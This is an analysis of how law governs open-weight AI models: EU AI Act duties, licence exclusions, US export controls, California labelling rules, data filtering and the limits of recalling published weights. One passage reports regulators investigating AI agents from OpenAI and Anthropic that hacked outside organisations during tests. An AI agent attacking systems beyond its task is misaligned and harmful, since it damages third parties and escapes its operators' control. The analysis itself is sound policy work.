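Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, which requires users to follow a separate acceptable use policy. That policy bars individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there from using Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text. The restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain the models.

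A start-up in Lyon therefore has no licence to build on these models. But Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that a company based in Boston may build a product with them and sell it in Lyon. The Boston company may also use developers in its own EU office, but not a subsidiary based in the EU.

This exclusion probably fails the Commission's test, because Meta expressly allows other companies to bring products containing the models to the EU. Meta would then be the provider of the model in the Boston company's product. The clause keeps European developers from using Llama 4 but would not relieve Meta of its duties under the Act. If the model reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply.

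Meta does not seem to have written the clause to avoid the AI Act. When it first announced in July 2024 that it would withhold multimodal models from the EU, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that it was not objecting to the Act. *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns* explains that EU regulators had told Meta it might be breaking privacy law by training models on Facebook and Instagram data.

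Meta's later open models appear to be available to European companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026. That licence grants worldwide rights. In October, Meta published the weights of the much larger Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions no exclusion of the EU, and the Dutch company Nebius is among those offering the model.

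Constantin writes that the EU exemption is built around Meta's practice of publishing weaker models and keeping the most powerful closed. Muse Glimmer's licence passes the EU test, but Muse Spark Open's probably does not. Meta describes the latter as having "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that some developers must pay or ask for permission.

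Tencent's exclusion is clearer than Meta's. Its licence for the video model HunyuanVideo, which a European user quotes in Arunderan's forum post *Hunyuan License?*, opens with a statement that it does not apply in the EU. The software firm IntuitionLabs reports that the current Hunyuan licence excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea. But this wording does not stop anyone in Europe from downloading the model. The Commission does not specify whether the wording is enough or whether the developer must also block European downloads, so a cautious developer would do both.

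### Enforcement without a European representative

Providers outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative there, but the provider of a qualifying open model does not. The AI Office can still write to such a provider and, if it breaks the remaining rules, fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Without a representative, nobody in the EU has a legal duty to keep the provider's documents or deal with the AI Office. If the provider also has no European assets, the Commission would probably need help from a foreign court or government to collect a fine.

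EU law is easier to enforce against a large company. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its image model Muse Image names an Irish subsidiary as the provider and gives 7 July 2026 as the date the model reached the EU market. The AI Office therefore has a company inside the EU to question. Alibaba also has European business it could lose. A small laboratory that only publishes weights has much less reason to answer the AI Office.

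A developer that wrongly believes its licence is open will not appoint a representative, so the AI Office will have no contact in the EU when it wants to challenge that belief. The EU could require exempt developers to give the AI Office an email address for official requests, which would cost them almost nothing. Developers could still ignore the requests, but they would find it harder to claim that they never received them.

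A foreign developer might respond to an AI law as DeepSeek responded to privacy law. In January 2025 the company told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The model's weights could still be downloaded, because they were on a public site and the order concerned the service.

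### Chinese developers and the EU codes

There is little public evidence of contact between Chinese developers and the AI Office, which has not named the recipients of its August 2026 information requests. The Commission's first list of signatories to the general-purpose AI code of practice, published in August 2025, included no major Chinese model developer. According to a Huxiu commentary, these developers were also missing from the roughly 190 signatories of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. The only Chinese-funded signatory it names is the computer maker Lenovo.

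Meta also declined to sign the general-purpose code. Signing is voluntary, so a company that doesn't sign is not necessarily breaking the law. But the European Commission expects companies that don't sign to report how they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and access. Orrick notes that the guidelines give no legal basis for expecting reports that the AI Office has not requested.

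Huxiu suggests that Chinese companies risk Beijing restricting exports of their weights if they promote their models in Europe, but face closer scrutiny from Brussels if they stay out of the codes. This is plausible, but the commentary cites no company that gives this reason for not signing. Developers of exempt open models also have less to gain from signing, because they have fewer duties to prove they have met.

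### What ties a foreign developer to California or New York

SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model, not just developers based in California, so a company in Hangzhou fits the description. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A hospital in Buffalo running downloaded weights might have met that condition.

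To enforce such a law, a state must be able to bring the developer before a court. The US Constitution generally allows this only if an out-of-state defendant has deliberately dealt with the state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear a claim against a British manufacturer whose machine had injured a worker there, because the company had not targeted New Jersey. A foreign laboratory that only uploads weights to a public site could make the same argument. A company that sells customers in California access to the model would have a much weaker case.

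The Constitution also limits how far a state can regulate business elsewhere. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit struck down a California rule that required royalties on art sold outside the state if the seller lived in California. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale within the state of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farmers affected were in other states.

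SB 53 falls between the two. A developer that openly publishes a model's weights cannot easily keep people in California from downloading them, so it would have to publish its transparency report before releasing the model anywhere. A court would probably accept this burden, because a good model card satisfies the requirement and the developer need not change the model. A foreign developer could also argue that only the federal government may regulate trade with other countries. These questions may stay theoretical until a widely used open-weight model crosses the state laws' compute threshold.

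### US export controls on weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the first US rule on exporting model weights, as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Reason reported that the framework also covered some foreign products made with American technology, and that exporters had until 15 May to comply.

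The rule did not apply to weights that a developer had "published", which under US export law means making them available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. *The open weight paradox* argues that this exclusion made the rule largely symbolic and that every open-weight model, including Llama, qualified automatically. The argument is right for a model under an MIT licence, but it may not be for Llama, whose licence puts conditions on redistribution. An American company might have needed an export licence to send unpublished weights to one foreign partner, but it did not need one to publish them worldwide.

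The rule excluded open-weight models because nobody can keep a public file from crossing a border. Just Security also links the exclusion to the backlash against SB 1047, which had shown how strongly developers would resist limits on open models. The rule also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because controlling them would have achieved little.

The licence requirement never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it.

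In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It is debatable whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model exports anything, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. China's draft controls do not count such access as an export.

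The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own hardware, according to Lawfare. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the order did not cause the release. But it gave Z.ai a good sales argument, and Huxiu likewise describes it as a reason for European companies to prefer models that no foreign government can switch off.

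The government lifted the controls on Anthropic after nearly three weeks. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes this as a sign that such restrictions are hard to sustain when similar models are available elsewhere. But Anthropic had agreed to add safeguards, so the government may have lifted the controls because it got what it wanted. According to Hedlin, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap persists, controls on a closed model can delay access to similar abilities by only a few months.

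People who doubt that governments can control published weights have proposed other points of control. Khawam argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Just Security describes the equipment for making advanced chips as one such chokepoint. It says controls there still cause costs and delays, but doubts that they can determine who leads in AI once models spread openly. Controls on the chips themselves may be losing some of their effect, since Huxiu writes that DeepSeek trained V4 entirely on Huawei chips. But Huawei needs advanced equipment to make such chips in large numbers, so equipment controls could still limit how many models Chinese companies train.

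In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes his main fear as authoritarian governments building models stronger than America's and using them for military superiority or repression. He considers it irrelevant to that danger whether the weights are public or whether American businesses use the models. On this view, a ban on downloading Chinese weights would not address the main threat, while controls on chips and equipment would at least make such models harder to train.

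The US government's best opportunity to control an American model is before release, while the developer has the only copy. But US export law generally excludes published material, so officials would have to narrow that exclusion before they could require a licence to publish weights. The licence requirement would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

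## Which developer duties still work after release

Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over copies, but the developer can still learn about problems and tell others about them. A law can reasonably require the developer to report a serious accident a year after release, but not to switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Publication does not affect duties that the developer must meet beforehand.

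### Duties before, at and after release

| When | Duty | Can an open-weight developer perform it? | Can a regulator check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Choose and filter training data | Yes | Partly, from records and by testing what the model knows |
| Before release | Test capabilities and safeguards | Yes | Yes, by repeating the tests on the published weights |
| Before release | Assess risks and decide whether to publish | Yes | Only from the developer's records |
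| Before release | Protect the weights from theft | Yes, until publication | Yes, by inspection |
| At release | Publish documentation and a safety framework | Yes | Easily whether they exist, partly whether they are accurate |
| After release | Monitor use | Only on its own service and in public sources | Its efforts, but not what it missed |
| After release | Report serious incidents | Only those it learns about | Partly, by comparison with news and police reports |
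| After release | Repair faults | It can publish a new version but not install it | Yes |
| After release | Revoke access | Rarely | Whether it sent a notice, but not whether everyone stopped |

If the developer's test report includes a digital fingerprint of the weights file, anyone can confirm that the tested model is the published one, whereas a company could change a closed model without changing its name. But only dated internal records can show whether the developer ran its tests before release or ignored an alarming result. In the EU, only the European Commission can enforce the model-level duties, so its AI Office would have to request those records.

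### What the Code of Practice requires before release

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. It sets out a single set of measures for both open and closed models and mentions public weights in only a few places.

Signatories must do most of the work before release. A signatory must adopt a safety framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. It must also identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Every assessment must cover loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

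Several of these rules are harder to satisfy for an open model. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, who, with open weights, can fine-tune the model. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how the company plans to release the model. The assessment also covers versions with few or no safeguards. A company that wants to publish weights therefore can't rely much on training the model to refuse harmful requests, and has to show that the risks would be acceptable without those refusals.

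SB 1047 would have created a similar obstacle in California, but the Code lets each company set its own limits and justify them to the AI Office. The company must normally also bring in independent evaluators. Under the Code, 20 business days is long enough for most tests.

One safeguard the Code suggests is staged release, which can include "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". The company first offers the model on its own servers, where it can log misuse and withdraw access, and publishes the weights later. This gives an open-weight developer evidence from real users while it can still decide not to publish the weights. The Code doesn't specify how long the first stage should last or what the company should learn from it, so a company could technically follow the suggestion by waiting a week and ignoring its logs.

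Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The Code also waives this duty for any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. Releasing a capable open-weight model can therefore relieve other companies of the duty to secure weaker closed models.

By the time the model reaches the market, the signatory must give the AI Office a report on its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the full report can be up to 15 business days late, provided the signatory promptly sends an interim version with those reasons. The delay does little harm for a closed model, because the signatory can still correct any problem the AI Office finds. For an open model, the AI Office might receive the test results three weeks after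 the first downloads. The Code would work better for open models if it did not allow late reports for them.

### Monitoring and incident reports after release

Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods for monitoring a model on the market, and an open-weight developer can use most of them. It can collect complaints, pay people who find flaws, support outside researchers, and search public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of its model. But it can log inputs and outputs only on its own service, where misuse is probably less of a concern than elsewhere because someone planning an attack has good reason to use a private copy.

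Writing about an earlier draft of the Code, De Gregorio argued that monitoring does not address the risks once weights are public. He noted that attackers can disable watermarks and keep no records, which makes it hard to trace an attack to a particular model. That is true of most private use, but developers can still find some evidence without access to anyone's logs. In August 2025, for example, the security company ESET found a ransomware program, later identified as a university prototype, that used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to write its attack scripts.

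The Code requires developers to keep monitoring a model until "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". The developer of a closed model can decide when that happens, but other companies may go on offering an open-weight model for years after its developer removes the download page. Read literally, this wording could extend the duty for as long as any company offers the model in the EU. Ending the duty when the developer itself stops offering the model would be more reasonable, but the Code does not settle this.

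The deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, so an open-weight developer doesn't break the rule merely because it is unaware of a stranger's misuse. But it must look for incidents in sources such as news and police reports and tell users how to report them.

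An open-weight developer may be unable to obtain some of the details required in an incident report. The report must eventually analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output. The provider of a closed model can usually look these up, but an open-weight developer depends on what the user, the victim or the police will share. The Code allows for this by requiring information "to the best of their knowledge".

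A signatory must also send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is "resolved", which requires corrective measures to reduce the related risks. The developer can close the case if publishing a repaired version is enough, but it might have to send updates indefinitely if the old copies must also become harmless.

The developer must also revise its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to think that its safety case no longer holds, for example because further training has changed the model's capabilities. The Code does not specify whether training by other people counts. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* raised the same problem with a draft of California's law, noting that the original developer may not know about a stranger's changes or be able to get information about them. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by tying its reports to what the developer itself deploys.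 Under the Code, a developer probably need not inspect thousands of fine-tuned versions, but it could not ignore a well-known one that had made its model an effective hacking tool. Revising the report would warn the AI Office, even though the developer could not undo the change.

Under the Code, signatories should also restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary" if the risks become unacceptable. Doing so is much harder once the weights are public.

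### Which open-weight developers signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral AI, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM among its signatories, all of which have published open weights. Smaller signatories with open models include Black Forest Labs, Pleias and LINAGORA. xAI, which has published the weights of older Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter.

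Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Nvidia are not on the list of signatories. The Code therefore lacks the support of the developers whose open models are most likely to pass the systemic-risk threshold, although some other important open-weight developers have signed it. The safety chapter usually has no effect on the small open models that signatories such as Google and OpenAI have published, because those models are below the threshold.

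### California's attempt to make developers revoke licences

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 was written on the assumption that developers keep control of their models after release. It requires makers of image, video and audio generators to put hidden labels in the content so that people can check its origin. Under the original wording, as given in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), a company had to require its licensees by contract to keep the labels working. If it knew that a licensee had disabled them, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

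Revoking the licence works for a model licensed to a few business customers under ordinary contracts, but not for an image generator published under Apache 2.0, whose copyright permission is expressly perpetual and irrevocable. If a design studio in Oakland removed the labelling code and wrote a blog post about it, a letter from the developer revoking the licence would have no legal effect. Slater describes this permanence as a protection for everyone who builds on open software, because the original developer cannot later withdraw permission.

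An early draft of SB 1000, a bill to amend the Act, would have made the conflict worse by cutting the time for revocation to 48 hours, according to a California Legislature analysis. GitHub, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla asked for changes, arguing that anyone who modifies and deploys a system already has their own duties under the Act. They proposed requiring developers only to notify downstream users of good practice, as the EU's code on labelling AI content allows.

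Some free-software advocates thought the conflict was exaggerated. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free-software licences, published a template letter arguing that the labelling requirements do not contradict open licences. The letter notes that the widely used General Public License already allows for such laws, because anyone who cannot obey both the licence and another legal duty must stop distributing the software. This is a good answer to people who think open licences excuse users from labelling rules, but it doesn't help a developer whom the law orders to revoke an irrevocable licence.

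SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect at once. As Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains, it replaces compulsory revocation with a procedure based on notice:

1. A developer that knows an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it breaks the Act has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice.
2. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using and offering it, and to report back.
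3. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it has done neither, the developer must tell the state's attorney general.

Under the text reproduced by CalMatters (2026), developers also do not have to monitor or investigate what licensees do. The developer of the Apache-licensed image generator can now comply by emailing the studio in Oakland and, if necessary, the attorney general. If an anonymous user abroad removes the labels, the developer does not have to act.

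*SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, an engineer's analysis of the August draft, goes further, arguing that developers who publish under permissive licences have no licensees "in the relevant sense". That seems too optimistic. The studio received its rights under a licence and has publicly identified itself, so the developer should send the notice once it knows.

The Act used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users, but the amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold. A hobbyist who publishes a small image generator may now have to provide labels and a free tool for checking them, although a link to someone else's tool can be enough. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

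The Act still requires labels that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Open-weight developers cannot guarantee this, because users can delete the labelling step. The engineer's analysis describes two possible readings: either the feasibility clause excuses open models from this requirement, or nobody may publish such models in California. A court would probably choose the first, because the Legislature would have had little reason to create a procedure for licensees who disable the labels if it meant to ban every system that allows them to.

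### Safeguards that survive a download

People with the weights can remove safeguards that a developer added after training. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start is more durable, but the developer has to do this before release. The Code lists filtering training data as a safeguard, though its example is data that teaches bad behaviour rather than dangerous facts.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, including text related to biological threats for some models and filtering it out for others. A list of key terms flagged suspicious documents, and a small classifier then selected which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did not measurably weaken the models' unrelated abilities.

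The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models. The models were still resistant after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models with safeguards added after training.

However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training text, so a determined group with more data and computing power might succeed. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. Filtering can stop a model from supplying a missing fact, but it does less against a user who already has the right documents and wants help understanding them.

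Filters also make mistakes, and one missed document can teach a model something its developer wanted to exclude. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method meant to tolerate such errors better. It steers knowledge of a chosen subject into a designated part of the model, which the developer deletes before release. In a test that removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with a standard method of removing knowledge after training. Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading open ones.

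Moonshot has tried filtering on a much larger model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering reversed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two.

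Hacking ability is probably harder to filter out than knowledge of biological weapons. Making a pathogen more dangerous requires specialised facts, many of which appear in a limited set of documents. A model can work out how to attack a program from general knowledge of code, networks and debugging, and developers can't remove that knowledge without ruining a coding model. Better filtering would also take abilities away from defenders, who need to find the same weaknesses. Samwald and colleagues mention a similar conflict in biology, where they want developers to reduce risks without unduly weakening useful medical abilities.

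A regulator can check the effect of filtering training data by testing and fine-tuning the published model. Checking how the developer filtered the data is harder, because the data is usually secret and a detailed list of the removed documents could guide attackers.

### Moving the duties to before release

Because of these limits, some proposals would concentrate duties on the period before publication. De Gregorio would control the release of specific dangerous capabilities instead of whole categories of models. For example, if tests showed that a model could consistently write working attacks on critical software flaws, the developer would face conditions on publishing it. He also suggests publishing most of a model while restricting its most sensitive parts, but admits this would be technically difficult.

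Duties that apply before release would let a regulator object while an objection still has some effect. They would also delay releases, and small developers would find it hardest to pay for good tests. A capability threshold could spare most of them that expense, provided a cheap first test could show that a model was far below the threshold.

Developers can't foresee everything people will do to a model once they have it, but they can test for some of it. Before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the result was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and, at most, slightly better than existing open models in biology. Testing a model modified this way is much more informative than testing whether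 the released version refuses harmful requests.

But such a test covers only the methods and tools available at the time. Suppose a company considers a score of 60% on some dangerous task unacceptable. Its model scores 40% as released and 55% after the company's best attempt at malicious fine-tuning. A year later, someone combines the model with better software tools and reaches 65%. The company could then limit access to a closed model, but it can't withdraw copies of an open one, so the five-point margin had to be large enough for every improvement people would make while those copies remained in use.

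The objection therefore supports stricter limits for open releases rather than less testing. The Code already requires a safety margin that accounts for later improvements and failed safeguards, and this margin should be wider for an open model. Staged release can reduce the uncertainty, but only if the stages are long enough. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights 12 days later, on 4 November. This gave it some time to learn from users, but less than the 20 business days the Code suggests for most tests.

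Lawmakers would still have good reason to require developers to monitor open models and report incidents after release. Developers can't fix the copies that criminals already have, but a report of misuse can alert hospitals and banks to the attacks. It also gives the developer and the regulator better evidence for deciding whether to publish the next model.

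## Withdrawing or recalling a model whose weights are public

The European Commission can order the developer of a general-purpose AI model to withdraw or recall it, and can fine the developer for refusing. Other people hold most copies of an open-weight model, so an order's effect depends largely on websites and cloud companies that the AI Act doesn't require to follow it.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

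Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only engage with providers informally until 2 August 2026. The European Commission still prefers to start with technical dialogues with providers, which it calls its "first tool of choice", and reserves formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

A formal case will usually start with a request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the Commission to request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to write, and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, but only for models that already count as having systemic risk.

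The European Commission can demand access for these evaluations under its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for the weights, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the provider's own staff have. The provider may also have to switch off any logging that would show what the Commission tested.

The AI Office needs much less help with an open model, because it can download the weights and test them in private. But such a test is not automatically an Article 92 evaluation, which requires one of the two legal grounds and consultation with the Board. The difference matters because the Commission cannot demand risk mitigation without an Article 92 evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure, which must all be "necessary and appropriate":

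| What the Commission may request | Further condition |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| Risk mitigation | An Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU |
| Restricting supply, withdrawal or recall | None |

The text makes a recall easier to request than risk mitigation. It also doesn't limit recall to models with systemic risk, so the Commission could in theory recall an exempt open model because its developer had no copyright policy. A court would almost certainly find that disproportionate if the developer could simply write the policy. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes recall as a way to enforce the provider's duties, which suggests that the Commission should first find a breach. The recital also gives providers the procedural rights in EU market surveillance law, including a chance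 to be heard before a decision unless the case is urgent.

Requests under Article 93 are close to orders because a provider can be fined for not complying. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules for models. The provider has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

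The provider of a systemic-risk model can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding instead of requesting measures. For example, an open-weight developer could promise to offer its next model only through its own servers for three months before publishing the weights.

The Commission's most useful power over open models may be the power to order interim measures, which comes from the procedural rules. In urgent cases, it can order measures that include keeping a model off the market if the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. Providers must report a planned systemic-risk model early, so the Commission could know about it months before anyone can download it. But a provider might challenge an interim order because Article 93 does not mention interim measures, and Article 101 lets the Commission adopt only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards"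 for proceedings about fines.

### Definitions written for AI systems

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, withdrawal means any measure meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means any measure meant to get a system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled after it has reached deployers (the people and organisations that use it). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which includes the 2026 amendments, still defines recall for systems. Article 93 applies both terms to models without redefining them.

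A court would probably adapt the definitions. Withdrawing a model can easily be read as ending its supply. Recall is harder to define because someone who returns a file can keep a copy, so recalling published weights could only mean getting people to delete them or stop using them.

Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, not on whether it succeeds. A developer that takes down its page, warns the users it knows and asks hosts to delete their copies has arguably carried out a recall, even if thousands of copies survive. The Commission could hardly treat the developer's failure to delete files on strangers' computers as negligence and fine it. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so on a literal reading even a fully successful recall would not affect hobbyists' copies.

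### The enforcement record to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first information requests, which Mätzler dates to 24 August, to more than 30 companies worldwide, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Accounts of who received them differ. Huxiu names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but notes that the Commission published no full list. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an Agence Europe report that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. An exempt open-weight developer could have received the copyright questions, since it must still have a copyright policy.

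On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen writes that the Commission had not previously raised recall in public in connection with specific incidents. OpenAI could switch off its models itself, so Regnier's answer does not show how the Commission would recall published weights.

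Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The hacking happened during tests, and some lawyers believe the Act's research exemption puts those tests beyond the Commission's reach. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports doubts among legal experts about how far the powers extend.

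The EU AI Act clearly applies to an open-weight model once a company has published it commercially in the EU, but by then the company can no longer control it. A model still in testing may fall outside the Act, although its developer could shut it down within minutes.

The Commission does not appear to have requested the withdrawal or recall of any model, open or closed. It has limited staff to build such a case. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission will probably depend partly on outsiders to find problems. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes a channel for companies that build on a model to report its provider, and another for whistleblowers.

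### An order followed from the developer to private machines

Suppose a company in Lyon trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it under Apache 2.0. Six months later, an Article 92 evaluation finds that, after a day of cheap fine-tuning, the model can break into hospital networks without human help. The Commission requests that the company withdraw and recall the model.

| Where the model is | Legal power | Likely result |
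|---|---|---|
| The developer's page and servers | Article 93, backed by fines | Official supply ends within hours |
| Hugging Face and ModelScope | None in the AI Act; possibly EU law on illegal online content | Hugging Face probably removes exact copies; ModelScope may not |
| Altered versions | Article 93, if whoever altered the model counts as its provider | Many stay online |
| Cloud companies selling access | None over the model itself; the Act's rules for systems may apply to their products | Large European hosts probably stop |
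| Firms using the model | The Act's rules for systems, mostly enforced by national authorities | Some products change, one at a time |
| Private machines | None in the AI Act | Copies remain in use |

The company can remove its own page the same day. Programs that fetch the model from that address then stop working, and users who don't look for another source lose access. But the company cannot revoke the permission it gave under Apache 2.0, so it has no copyright claim against people who lawfully share other copies. A more restrictive licence might have let it demand the removal of those copies. The licence that best fits the EU's test of openness therefore leaves the developer with the fewest ways to carry out a recall.

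#### Repositories

Article 93 applies to providers, and Hugging Face isn't one because it did not develop the model. It isn't a distributor under the Act either, since that definition covers only companies that supply AI systems.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, may offer another way to get copies removed. A website that stores users' files can lose its protection from liability if it knows that a file is illegal and does not act quickly. National authorities can also order removal where another law gives them that power. It is unsettled whether the weights of a withdrawn model count as illegal content. The Digital Services Act defines the term broadly enough to cover information connected with unlawful supply, but a request under Article 93 of the AI Act binds only the model's provider, so someone else who uploads the same file may not be breaking any rule.

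Hugging Face might remove the copies without settling that question. In June 2022, without an order from any authority, it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an abusive web forum. Alibaba's ModelScope serves mainly Chinese users. The order concerns the EU market, so ModelScope could comply fully by blocking European visitors, though some would get around the block with a VPN.

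#### Copies and altered versions

A website can find exact copies of a model by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and so does compressing the model to run on a smaller computer, as many users routinely do. To find altered copies, the website would have to rely on names and descriptions, or on software that measures how similar two sets of weights are.

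Some altered versions are small files that contain only the changes and must be combined with the original model to work. If the original is removed, newcomers cannot use these files, but anyone who already has both still can.

If the person who altered the model counts as a provider, the Commission can send that person a separate request. Otherwise it can send a request only to the company in Lyon, which has no control over the altered file.

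#### Companies that host or use the model

A cloud company that lists the model in a catalogue and charges for each answer can remove it in minutes. It would probably do so after a public finding about hospital networks, because its customers might sue if the model harmed them. A company that only rents out computers usually does not know which model a customer has installed.

When a firm builds the model into a product, the product is an AI system, so the Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall apply to it. The AI Office supervises systems from the same provider as the model and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others. For example, Article 83 of the Act lets them withdraw or recall a high-risk system if its provider does not correct certain formal faults, such as missing documentation.

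But these authorities need their own legal grounds. A recruitment tool might provide those grounds, while a program that sorts a company's invoices probably wouldn't, even if it used the same weights. The company may replace the model anyway, but this can take months, as it would at DoorDash. An order with a one-week deadline could therefore disrupt a lawful business without stopping any attackers.

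#### Private machines

Copies of a model on private machines work without an internet connection. Police can seize a computer if they suspect a crime, but they cannot search every laptop for a file that the owner obtained lawfully.

### What happened in real cases

Nobody has tested a legal recall of public weights, but developers and regulators have tried several narrower measures.

In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and people began sharing them through BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a program that downloaded the weights. GitHub removed the program, but copies of the weights kept spreading. By mid-March, a volunteer had published software for running LLaMA on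 an ordinary laptop, and researchers were building new models on it.

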